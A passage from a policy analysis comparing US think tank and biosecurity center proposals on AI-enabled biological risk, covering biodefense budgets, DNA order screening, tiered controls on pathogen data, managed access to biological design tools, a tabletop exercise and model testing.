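6. Set enforceable rules for US-funded expeditions that look for new viruses in places such as bat caves.
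7. Fund continuing research on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology.
8. Develop better protective equipment and training for laboratory and health workers.

Seven of the eight would make sense even if LLMs did not exist. The working group was at least as worried about who was in charge as it was about LLMs. Experts repeatedly told it that they didn't know who in the White House led policy on biosafety and biosecurity. The group wanted whoever held that role to work with the intelligence agencies to rank the most serious biological risks, which would have given officials a firmer basis for decisions than the judgment of think tank authors.

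The group describes its proposals as affordable but gives no total cost, and says that an "expedited costing exercise" should come next. It does suggest that when agencies fund research on viral families with pandemic potential, they reserve 1 to 4 percent of each grant for safety and security, or $20,000 to $80,000 of a $2 million grant. The lower sum would not buy much, though CSIS also proposes a separate fund for safety research.

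The 38 signatories include Allen, who later co-wrote CSIS's bioterrorism report, and Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the White House. Others are Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Jaime Yassif, NTI's vice president for biological policy, and executives from the drug company Merck and a biotechnology trade association. They signed as individuals, and the text conveys a "majority consensus" that nobody had to endorse in full, so readers can't tell who supported which action. Because the people overlap, agreement between CSIS and the specialist centers is not always independent confirmation.

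On AI, the group wanted civilian and military agencies to study the risks of biological design tools (BDTs), look for ways to stop LLMs from lowering "knowledge barriers", and monitor the automation of research. Nine months later, CNAS included experimental instructions and laboratory automation in its list of capabilities to watch. The CSIS group did not estimate the size of the danger, which was reasonable because almost nobody had measured uplift at the time.

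For the nearer term, it also called on the government to work only with LLM developers committed to safe models, such as those that had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments earlier in 2023. The government could do this without a new law. But a developer's promise is weaker evidence of safety than a test, and the condition gives the government little influence over developers that don't want to work with it.

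### The 2026 report and its four areas

Two years later, the alliance was trying to save existing programs as well as start new ones. It had made a similar appeal in CSIS's *A New Era in Health Security*, asking the administration and Congress to stabilize and modernize core capabilities. Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues (2026) present the fuller plan in *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general, was the first director of the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy.

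The alliance launched a biodefense working group in the fall of 2025. Its members looked for serious risks that the government could reduce quickly, examined earlier reviews of US biodefense and chose actions for the coming year. They used the first Trump administration's 2018 National Biodefense Strategy as their framework. The resulting report synthesizes expert opinion and earlier work and contains no new experiment or model of the risk. Friedrichs and colleagues point out that every administration since 1996 has published a biodefense strategy or plan. Congress has never fully funded one, and no administration has fully carried one out.

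**Surveillance.** The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Agriculture Department, the military and the veterans' health system all collect data on disease, but nobody combines the data well. The government still sends some public health data by fax. Friedrichs and colleagues recommend making the CDC responsible for combining all this data. They would also close BioWatch, a detection system that the government deployed after the 2001 anthrax attacks and last updated in 2011. In its place, the CDC would combine wastewater testing, samples from travelers and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would regain a unit for biological threats. The State Department would negotiate access to foreign data and samples, because US withdrawal from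 the World Health Organization has cut the supply of international samples by 60 percent.

**Biosafety and biosecurity.** No single US agency oversees biological laboratories. The working group follows the emerging-biotechnology commission in proposing a body in the Commerce Department that would monitor compliance, collect incident reports and stop irresponsible research. The group would also require a wide range of institutions to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and would write safety conditions into research grants and trade agreements.

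The **biodefense enterprise** consists of the scientists, agencies and companies that develop and supply tests, treatments and vaccines. CSIS wants the health department to keep three bodies in their established roles: the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the Strategic National Stockpile and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). It also wants Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) to "guarantee" that medical countermeasures reach people within 100 days after a dangerous pathogen is identified. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Congress can't guarantee that a vaccine will work, even if it funds a faster attempt.

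**Response and recovery.** State and local authorities would get emergency reserves and more freedom to hire staff, and states would recognize one another's medical licenses. The FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State Departments would get better at identifying who was behind an attack. Agencies would work with clinicians and other trusted people to reach communities that distrust official health advice.

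A proposed White House Office of Biopreparedness appears in three of the four areas. It would be part of the National Security Council and coordinate the relevant budgets of eight departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the intelligence community. The eight departments don't include Homeland Security, which is odd because that department runs BioWatch and includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which leads much of the government's disaster response.

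CSIS calls the recommendations "eminently affordable" but again does not estimate their cost. Its figures are for funding cuts. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would cut existing biodefense funding of $30.276 billion by $3.372 billion, or about 11 percent. The administration had also proposed, and begun to make, cuts of 35 percent at BARDA, 40 percent at the National Institutes of Health and more than 50 percent in support for state and local public health. Reversing the direct biodefense cut alone would take about $3.4 billion more than the president requested, and a new surveillance system or more factories would cost extra. The working group suggests saving money by ending inefficient programs, but names only BioWatch.

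### AI as a threat and as a tool

Friedrichs and colleagues write that AI and wider access to computing power and biotechnology are making biological weapons "cheaper, faster, and easier" to develop. They don't estimate AI's share of the change, distinguish LLMs from biological design tools, or discuss any uplift trials. Their claim is therefore broader and less well supported than the Wadhwani AI Center's estimate six months earlier. The claim would be a poor basis for restricting a particular kind of model, but the working group does not propose that.

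The working group asks OSTP, the White House science office, to work with leading AI companies on safety practices, and ODNI to speed up its annual assessments of risks from AI and biotechnology. The OSTP proposal would require the office to act but doesn't specify what the companies would have to do. The group also doesn't mention CAISI, although Adamson and Allen had made its funding their first recommendation.

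The same report presents AI as a way to detect outbreaks earlier. Software could look for unusual patterns in hospital records, wearable-device data and social media, supplementing laboratory tests of wastewater. These signals can mislead because people also search for symptoms and post about feeling ill during an ordinary flu season. CSIS gives no results for such systems, so it offers as little evidence for AI's benefits as for its risks.

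### Why preparation does not depend on AI's share of the risk

Drexel and Withers of CNAS began with AI rather than health security, but they made a similar recommendation in 2024, calling for more agile and flexible US biodefenses. This is a general aim in the summary of their report, while CSIS describes what it might involve. A stockpiled vaccine against a known virus may be useless against a new one, but sequencing can reveal an unfamiliar pathogen and manufacturers can adapt an mRNA vaccine to it. Spare factory capacity and simpler hiring rules also add flexibility, though neither has much to do with AI.

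Both proposals rely on the fact that a contagious disease has to be found and contained in much the same way whether it came from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist. If an outbreak of any origin doubles every five days, finding it 20 days earlier means finding it at one-sixteenth the size.

This also makes the disagreement about AI less important. Suppose, with invented figures, that natural outbreaks and accidents create a 2 percent chance of a severe epidemic each year, and that experts disagree about whether AI-assisted attacks add 0.1 or 1 percentage point. On the higher estimate, a measure that works only against such attacks is worth ten times as much, but one that works against every severe epidemic is worth only about 43 percent more, because the total risk rises from 2.1 to 3 percent. Officials can therefore justify the general measure without knowing which estimate is right.

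They still need to estimate the danger to decide how much to spend and how to divide the money between prevention and response. Some attacks would also differ greatly from a natural outbreak. Testing wastewater for pathogens would do little against a toxin that doesn't spread between people. An attacker might release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one that resists existing drugs, and overwhelm a system that had planned for a single source. Even a fast response begins after people are infected. CSIS allows for this by combining general preparation with DNA screening and intelligence on weapons programs.

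### Mauroni's criticism

Al Mauroni, who co-wrote the article about China and biological warfare, likes many of the 2026 recommendations but objects to how the working group reached and framed them. He argues in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?* that "biological threats" is too broad a category for policy. He divides the field into disease prevention, bioterrorism response, military biodefense, laboratory safety and agricultural security, and writes, "Biodefense is something the military does, period." Different agencies handle these areas under different congressional committees, and he thinks mixing them wastes money.

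Mauroni also rejects the working group's definitions. The group defines biosafety as protecting the United States and the world against accidental releases, and biosecurity as protecting them against the deliberate use of biological weapons. Mauroni prefers narrower definitions, in which biosafety protects laboratory workers and their neighbors, and biosecurity uses locks and access controls to keep dangerous organisms away from the wrong people. He cites definitions from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. But the office's definition of biosecurity includes "deliberate release, or misuse", so it falls between his and CSIS's.

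The report's wording is loose, as he says. Its introduction defines biosecurity as protection against deliberate misuse of biological agents, but a later chapter narrows this to the deployment of weapons. This weakens the recommendations less than he suggests, because they mostly give separate jobs to separate agencies. For example, the proposed Commerce body would deal with laboratories, while ODNI would monitor foreign weapons. His objection to mixing threats applies most strongly to the plan for one White House office to coordinate the budgets.

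Mauroni predicts that Congress will never let such an office tell it how to fund these programs. CSIS proposes a weaker office, which would integrate agencies' budget requests and spending plans but leave funding decisions to Congress. But his political point still holds, because committees that control separate budgets have little reason to welcome a combined one. He also asks why a new office should coordinate biological emergencies when Homeland Security coordinates others. The working group does not explain how the two would divide the work, and it leaves Homeland Security off the budget list, which makes the question harder to answer.

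Mauroni would rather keep the existing pandemic office and have it deal only with natural outbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with his admission that response and recovery have much in common across natural, accidental and deliberate events. Officials may not know in the first days of an outbreak which kind they face. He therefore accepts much of the argument for shared preparation, and disagrees with CSIS mainly about prevention, oversight and money.

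Mauroni suspects the working group chose the 2018 strategy to flatter President Trump. The group did pass over the Biden administration's 2022 version, and it credits the 2018 strategy with creating Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program that Mauroni calls an "ad-lib effort". But he also says the two strategies are basically the same in framework and content, so the choice probably affected the tone of the recommendations more than their substance. He considers both strategies failures. CSIS attributes such failures to a lack of money and leadership, while Mauroni blames the attempt to manage all biological threats together. No government has fully funded a strategy, so the record can't show which explanation is right.

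A larger weakness of the method, which he does not develop, is that CSIS does not rank its recommendations, although it calls them "prioritized". It lists 22 numbered proposals, one of them in five parts, without giving the criteria for choosing them, so a lawmaker with money for only three would not know which to fund.

Mauroni is less persuasive on spending and AI. He answers the requests for money by noting that US health care spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, but most of that pays for treating patients. The $30.3 billion biodefense budget is less than 0.6 percent of the total. He also writes that he is "completely not concerned" about the convergence of AI and biotechnology, but gives no reason. That position became harder to defend once Anthropic began treating its models as able to help people with basic training obtain known weapons.

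### What Washington has taken up

Mauroni said the report had no "chance in hell" of being adopted. Congress and the administration have since acted on several of the same subjects, though generally more narrowly than the report proposed. These efforts also have other supporters and originated before the report.

The clearest example is PAHPA, whose authorization lapsed at the end of 2023. Many of its powers have depended on temporary extensions in spending bills (Reiling 2026, *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*). Representatives Neal Dunn, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took up the renewal in spring 2026 and asked for outside advice, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, an article from ASTHO, the association of state health officials. CSIS's *Health Security* lists an October commentary by Friedrichs and Sophia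 Hirshfield, another of the report's authors, that urged Congress to renew and modernize the law.

Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on November 24, 2026. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) lists support for medical countermeasures, the national stockpile, hospitals and local health departments among the bill's aims. These aims match much of what CSIS requested, but the bill has very little time to pass before the current Congress ends in January.

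The administration has kept ASPR, as CSIS requested. The agency reports that it has released a strategic plan for 2026 to 2029 (ASPR, 2026), and Holland & Knight (2026) listed a Senate hearing for July 15 on a nominee to lead it. Neither the plan nor the nomination shows whether the agency has enough money.

The main surveillance initiative comes from Homeland Security instead of the CDC. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported in September that the department's science directorate wanted more testing sites, industry partnerships and staff for biosurveillance. ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* adds that the directorate is testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway and considering sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It is also offering up to $999,990 in prizes for algorithms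 that detect signs of a threat in metagenomic data, a direct defensive use of AI. Officials say they want to improve data sharing across agencies, but without an agreed role for the CDC, a new Homeland Security program could add to the fragmentation that CSIS wants to end.

The November 2026 policy on DNA screening is narrower than the mandate recommended in both CSIS reports. The administration also issued a new policy on high-risk research in July 2026, two and a half years after the deadline in the first of the eight actions.

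Progress is less evident on the central White House role that both reports recommended. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged President Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies.

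## Where the biosecurity centers differ

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) have also advised Washington on AI and biology, usually in more technical detail than CNAS or CSIS. The Center for Health Security is a research center in Baltimore that has worked on epidemics for more than 25 years. NTI is a Washington nonprofit whose biology program, NTI | bio, works on biosecurity and global health security. Both want to control biological design tools (BDTs), or the data used to build them, before anyone can copy them, a problem that CNAS and CSIS left largely unresolved.

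### Johns Hopkins: pandemics first

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* says governments should, at a minimum, address two harms. AI could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and to create new pathogens that start pandemics among people, animals or plants.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, give the reasons for this focus. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can harm large groups of people, but that harm is self-limiting, whereas a pandemic keeps growing and the measures needed to contain it do further damage. Testing an AI model for every possible misuse would also take too much effort, so testers should begin with the worst outcomes. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more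 common accidents.

Some invented figures show how this reasoning works. If a toxin attack that kills 100 people has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is five deaths a year. If a pandemic that kills 10 million has a one in 100,000 chance each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. By this reasoning, the pandemic deserves more attention even though it is 5,000 times less likely. But nobody can measure such a small probability, and if it were one in 10 million, the pandemic's expected toll would be only one death a year.

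*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, says that testers should judge these risks "regardless of human intent". A virus that escapes from a careful scientist's laboratory therefore matters as much as one that a terrorist releases. This view is closer to that of CNAS, which worries about accidents, than to the CSIS report on bioterrorism. The paper also criticizes tests of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" because they are ambiguous and hard to apply to a design tool. RAND and OpenAI had measured roughly this kind of help.

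The center's alternative is a list of dual-use capabilities of concern. Pannu and colleagues started from the US government's 2024 policy on high-risk research, which names 13 kinds of experimental result that call for a risk assessment. For each, they gave examples of corresponding AI capabilities. One kind of result is a pathogen that spreads more easily, and the matching AI capability is designing or modeling changes that would make it do so. They recommend that testers give priority to four of the 13, which involve pathogens with pandemic potential: making them more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in people, and recreating or acquiring them. When the list appeared in May 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the AI examples, designing viral variants that evade immunity.

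The center lists weapons aimed at a particular ethnic group, sex or age group, but not in its priority group, whereas CNAS made genetic susceptibility one of its four areas to watch. They differ because CNAS asks what might make a state reconsider biological weapons, while the center asks what could start a pandemic.

Pannu and colleagues reject lists of pathogens because a list can't cover what technology will make possible, which is much the same reason Adamson and Allen of CSIS give. They still consider such lists useful for controlling access to physical organisms. Their own list is more specific than CNAS's indicators, but it also lacks numerical thresholds. They want developers to set thresholds in advance and decide what to do when a model crosses one.

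Even with a threshold, testing would be difficult. The surest way to find out whether an AI-designed virus works is to make it, which could cause the accident the test was supposed to prevent. Pannu and colleagues therefore support "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a safer task to measure the same ability. The bacteriophage study that came out four months later was in effect a proxy of this kind, though its purpose was to design useful viruses.

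### Controls on biological data

The proposal that differs most from those of CNAS and CSIS is to control the data used to train biological models. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace it to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after the meeting. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal in *Science*, and a related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the technical controls. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, RAND, Fordham, Stanford and Oxford wrote the second paper, so it is only partly the center's work.

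Their evidence comes from models whose developers left out data on viruses. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses after its developers excluded viral proteins, and Evo 2 has a similar weakness. Several of the authors then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it had not seen. This suggests that the data matter and that leaving them out of one model is not enough. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict access to the data itself, using five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

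| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between hosts, survive or escape detection | Users must prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
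| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening before access, with the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these examples don't include large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. They want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use.

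They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules for all scientists, including those in private companies. Scientists would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. These two guarantees are practical answers to old complaints about committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and give scientists few ways to challenge their decisions. NIH would not run the system in the long term, because Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that the largest funder of basic research can be objective about the risks of the work it pays for.

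The draft doesn't yet meet its authors' own standard for clear rules. They criticize existing policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they define all four restricted levels with the same phrase. They expect the board to replace these definitions with objective ones that specify viral families and quantities of data. BDL-3's requirement for confidential computing, which hides data even from the people who run the computer, is also doubtful, because the paper says that keeping data hidden throughout the research process "may be very difficult or impossible".

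The rules would cover only newly created data. This makes them more practical, because nobody can recall data already on public servers, but anyone could still train a model on it. How much that matters depends on whether a model needs measurements of what a virus does, such as how well it spreads, or can learn enough from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues assume the measurements are especially important. They acknowledge that some models, including those behind the bacteriophage study, relied on sequences, and say they would have to revise the framework if that approach worked more generally.

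Restricting data is also a problem during outbreaks, because open data is most valuable when a new virus is spreading. The paper proposes lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exception is sensible, but officials would have to act within days, and the data would remain public after the outbreak ended.

Despite these weaknesses, the proposal would help address open-weight models that people have already downloaded, unlike the CNAS and CSIS proposals. Controls on data could make it harder to add to them the dangerous knowledge that developers left out. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this would reduce the concern about releasing some models openly. Data are also a good target for controls because producing them takes laboratories, money and expertise, whereas computing power keeps getting easier to obtain.

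The proposal would do much less about the danger CSIS emphasized most, because a novice who asks an LLM how to make a known virus doesn't need restricted data on how to improve one. Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The levels also cover only viruses, so they would not restrict data on toxins, even though designing toxins was the only kind of design misuse that the National Academies considered already possible in 2025.

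Some researchers would review a biological model's risks and benefits even earlier, before anyone builds it. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper that the center includes among its publications, covers such reviews.

### NTI: guardrails and managed access

NTI | bio concentrates on the design tools themselves. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, an NTI paper based on interviews with more than 20 experts, Carter and Wheeler divide the possible measures into built-in guardrails and managed access. Built-in guardrails are technical features of a design tool, which might check requests and results and refuse the dangerous ones, or attach a signed record of the design process to each sequence. A DNA supplier could use that record to judge what the customer was trying to make, which might help with new sequences that match nothing in a database. Carter and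 Wheeler also suggest leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training.

Users who have the whole model can remove most of these features, so the other protections depend on managed access, which means giving a tool only to vetted users. Carter and Butchello (2026) develop this idea in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drawing on six case-study interviews, 15 further interviews and a workshop. They sort tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest-risk tools in full to everyone.

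What a user receives matters as much as who the user is. The code shows how a model works, but training one also requires data. With both, a competent person with enough computing power can build a model that performs as well as the original. A user who has the weights and code already has the trained model. Carter and Butchello point out that restricting the data can therefore restrict the model, which connects NTI's approach with the data levels. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on both proposals, also treats them as complementary.

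A developer can host the tool and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API), which avoids handing over these parts and keeps the guardrails in place. Because this is safer than a download, Carter and Butchello would let developers apply the less demanding checks of a lower risk level. Some of their interviewees added that an API with basic checks could make it harder for LLMs and other automated programs to use a design tool without a verified person behind them.

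Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version through an API, while users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. A small university group may not be able to afford such a service, which was one of the main objections to restricting design tools. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where necessary. If funders agree, this answers the objection about cost better than anything in the CNAS or CSIS reports.

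NTI's framework leaves open who counts as a legitimate user. Strict checks based on a university address would exclude capable scientists in poorer countries or at small companies, so NTI treats fair access as a principle equal to security. Looser checks would help these scientists but also an attacker with a convincing story. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer who wants the recognition that comes with open publication can ignore it.

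NTI has also tried to make DNA screening more consistent between countries. In February 2024, it launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organization based in Geneva. According to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*, NTI also launched the Common Mechanism, an international tool for screening DNA orders, that year. IBBIS began with DNA synthesis and plans to take on other subjects. It could help with the foreign suppliers that worried CSIS, since suppliers in any country can adopt a shared tool without waiting for a treaty. But IBBIS relies on norms, tools and incentives, and cannot force companies to comply.

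The organization has also begun to apply managed access. When Microsoft and its partners published the study in which AI-altered proteins got past screening software, they worked with IBBIS to restrict the data and tools that could help someone do the same. This is a small test of managed access, because other scientists need some of that material to check the result and improve the software.

### The Munich exercise

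In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference gathered 14 senior participants for a tabletop exercise, a discussion of how to respond to an invented crisis. They came from government, industry, universities and think tanks, and included two people from the DNA company Twist Bioscience, two from Chinese organizations, and Juan Zarate, a nonresident adviser at CSIS. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that December.

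In the scenario, an extremist group called KILL-9 uses BDTs to engineer a virus and releases it in several cities of a fictional country. The group is well funded, includes trained microbiologists and virologists, and poses as a biotechnology startup to buy DNA and equipment. Within about 13 months of the first detection, the virus infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. Participants discussed the outbreak as it developed, then acted as an international commission and considered how to prevent another.

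They found the scenario plausible and agreed that existing security arrangements could not deal with it. They thought AI was lowering the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the harm those weapons could do, though some argued that physical materials and tacit knowledge would remain obstacles. They saw a need for an international forum on the risks and warned against measures that would sacrifice the benefits of AI in biology.

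The death toll is not evidence about AI. Two Deloitte employees built the epidemic model that produced it, and the scenario's writers chose the model's most important assumption, that one in ten infected people would need a ventilator. The exercise also can't show how likely such an attack is, because participants reacted to a story that already assumed the design tools worked. Finding a story plausible is much easier than showing that someone could carry out the attack. The report gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell how widely each view was shared.

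The exercise is more useful as a comparison of policies. Participants rated managed access as the most promising way to prevent misuse of BDTs, because they expected it to work fairly well without slowing science much. They also liked financial incentives, such as requiring scientists to follow security rules in return for grants. Most saw value in built-in screening but doubted the current technology, and one said the tools "aren't very good". Some suspected that codes of conduct would be "security theater". Participants were sharply divided on punishments.

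Participants gave the least support to controls on training data, which Bloomfield and colleagues would propose a year later. Most wanted to reject these controls or explore them only in limited cases, because so much biological data is already public. However, Severance and colleagues say the group hardly discussed private data or data not yet produced. The later proposal covers only newly created data, so the exercise gives little reason to reject it.

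In the scenario, KILL-9 might have passed the checks that managed access, the favorite option, depends on, because it had qualified scientists and a convincing company. An amateur without credentials would have been much easier to exclude. Strict checks on the group's projects might have exposed it, and a developer who ran the tool through an API might have noticed suspicious requests, but both require more than confirming that the user is a scientist.

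The exercise and the CSIS report also assume different attackers. Adamson and Allen's "evil morons" have little training and rely on an LLM, while KILL-9 is already trained and uses specialized tools to make a more dangerous weapon. Participants agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could do this in early 2025, though less skilled ones might soon be able to. This view was close to that of the August CSIS report, which predicted that LLMs would help novices before design tools could produce a pandemic pathogen.

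### SecureBio and the market for tests

Unlike NTI and the Center for Health Security, SecureBio mainly builds tests of AI models. The nonprofit helped create the virology test on which o3 outscored most experts. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. The team built several unpublished tests and two tests for LLM agents. In one of the agent tests, agents could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent when a task required many steps.

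Mueller and Donoughe say that all the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have cited SecureBio's tests in safety documents. SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter training data for several leading models. CNAS had asked in 2024 for investment in new ways of dealing with hazardous information, and this filtering is one of the few working methods that an outside biosecurity group has given developers.

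Mueller and Donoughe write that it "remains an open question" how performance on such tests translates into real risk. Policymakers who cite the virology result as evidence that novices are close to making weapons are drawing a conclusion that the test's builders don't draw. SecureBio's priorities for 2026 include the question of how test performance relates to real risk and the harder question of whether AI helps people who are already leading experts.

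### The four bodies on the same questions

The table compares CNAS's 2024 report and CSIS's 2025 report with the main positions of the two specialist bodies.

| Question | CNAS | CSIS | Center for Health Security | NTI \| bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts most? | Catastrophes, including accidents | Bioterrorism, from local attacks to pandemics | Pandemics in people, animals or plants | Global catastrophes from engineered pathogens |
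| Whom does it fear? | Nonstate actors soonest, then states and careless developers | Terrorists, especially novices with LLMs | Anyone who could cause a pandemic, even by accident | Malicious users of design tools, including skilled groups |
| Where should controls apply? | AI models, DNA suppliers and cloud labs | DNA orders and government tests of models | Training data, models before release and DNA orders | Access to design tools and DNA orders |
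| Who should act? | The federal government | Congress, CAISI and the White House science office | Congress, through mandates and an independent board | Developers, funders and hosting platforms, with governments in support |
| What original evidence did it produce? | None from experiments | None from experiments | A list of capabilities, and staff work on retraining Evo 2 | Interviews, case studies and an exercise |
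| How much weight does US competitiveness get? | High, though racing is also a danger | High, so measures should not slow industry | Some, but public safety comes first | Little, with more attention to fair access worldwide |

The largest disagreement about harm is between CSIS's terrorism report and the Center for Health Security. Adamson and Allen would take a failed or local attack seriously because terrorism has political effects even when few people die, while the center would give it a lower priority. But CSIS's separate public health group focuses mainly on outbreaks of any origin, so it is closer to the center than to its CSIS colleagues who work on AI. Mauroni criticized the group for mixing too many biological threats together, and he could similarly criticize the center for refusing to separate accidents from attacks.

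All four want DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The specialists put more effort into stopping dangerous designs before they reach a supplier. Pannu and colleagues argued in 2024 that once someone publishes a dangerous design, people in countries that don't require screening can use it. CSIS focuses more on the DNA order because it is a physical step where a company can refuse to supply the buyer. That reasoning holds for most terrorists in the United States, while the argument from Pannu and colleagues holds for states and for buyers who have access to a foreign supplier or their own DNA synthesis machine.

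The clearest disagreement about government power is over compulsory testing of AI models. In April 2024, before either think tank published its main report, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) recommended requiring tests of highly capable models for pandemic risks before release. The Center for Health Security submitted the response with NTI | bio, the Federation of American Scientists and another university institute. CNAS's later reports did not go that far. The response also called for strong checks on users, samples and experiments to be in place before or alongside a proposed national network of cloud labs. CNAS wrote only one line on that subject.

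Competitiveness accounts for part of this difference. The commission that received the 2024 response had suggested comparing American work on AI and biotechnology with that of strategic rivals. Hopkins and colleagues called such comparisons useful but wrote that oversight policies "should not be primarily calibrated" to them. They also wrote that managing the worst risks would help America continue to lead safely. CNAS is more likely to consider how a rule would affect the American lead over China. NTI's foreword to the Munich report goes furthest in the other direction, warning that the pursuit of superiority in AI could become "a race to the bottom" on safety.

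All four organizations have about equally little experimental evidence. The two biosecurity centers know more about how design tools work, and the retraining of Evo 2 was an experiment, but neither center has measured whether a tool helps someone build a dangerous pathogen. NTI's interviews and exercise collected expert opinion, which is also much of the evidence in the CSIS report. The most informative measurements came from SecureBio, Active Site and the AI developers.

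### Authors and funders

The biosecurity centers also draw on people from outside biology. Doni Bloomfield, first author on both data papers, teaches law at Fordham, while Jassi Pannu is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins's school of public health and is also affiliated with Stanford's medical school. Sarah Carter, who co-wrote both NTI papers on design tools, runs a science policy consultancy, and her coauthor Nicole Wheeler leads a research group at the University of Birmingham. SecureBio's team combines virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The main CNAS and CSIS reports came from technology and AI programs, which relied more on outside experts for the biology, though CSIS's health-security group had its own medical expertise.

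Several of the specialist projects share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It paid for NTI's exercise and supported several authors of the data paper. Gifts from Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures, funded RAND's contribution to that paper. Other authors received money from the Greenwall Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and NIH, among others. According to the paper, no funder had a role in the research. These disclosures cover the individual authors, not the Center for Health Security's budget. Sentinel Bio paid for NTI's work on managed access.

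Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has a multiyear grant from Coefficient Giving and research grants from an AI industry forum. SecureBio also licenses its tests to AI developers and has contracts with CAISI and the EU's AI Office. It therefore earns money from some of the companies whose models it tests, as auditors in other industries do.

When reports share a funder, their agreement may be weaker evidence than the same agreement among separately funded reports. Shared funding doesn't show that a result is wrong or that the funder influenced it. It also doesn't show whether the specialists depend on their donors more than CNAS or CSIS depend on theirs.

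### Judgment, audience and instrument

The four bodies also share people and sources, which suggests that they are not two opposing schools. Adamson and Allen thank staff from the Center for Health Security and NTI for comments on the 2025 report, and they rely on the virology test that SecureBio helped build. Specialists from the center and NTI had already signed CSIS's eight actions, and the center endorsed the recommendations from CNAS's international dialogue.

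In 2025, the Center for Health Security considered the risk low but expected it to grow, much as CNAS had the year before. People outside Washington are also concerned about misuse. Chan and colleagues cite interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organizations, of whom 76 percent called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74 percent wanted clearer standards.

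Much of the remaining difference comes from who the intended readers are and what each group proposes they do. CSIS writes for lawmakers, so it asks for budgets and agency tasks, while Carter and Butchello write for scientists and their funders, so they explain how to run a tool responsibly. A government could adopt CSIS's screening system, NTI's managed access and the data levels together, because each applies at a different stage. NTI is already developing a standard for records that would accompany AI-designed sequences to DNA suppliers, which would link the design tool to the screening of the order.

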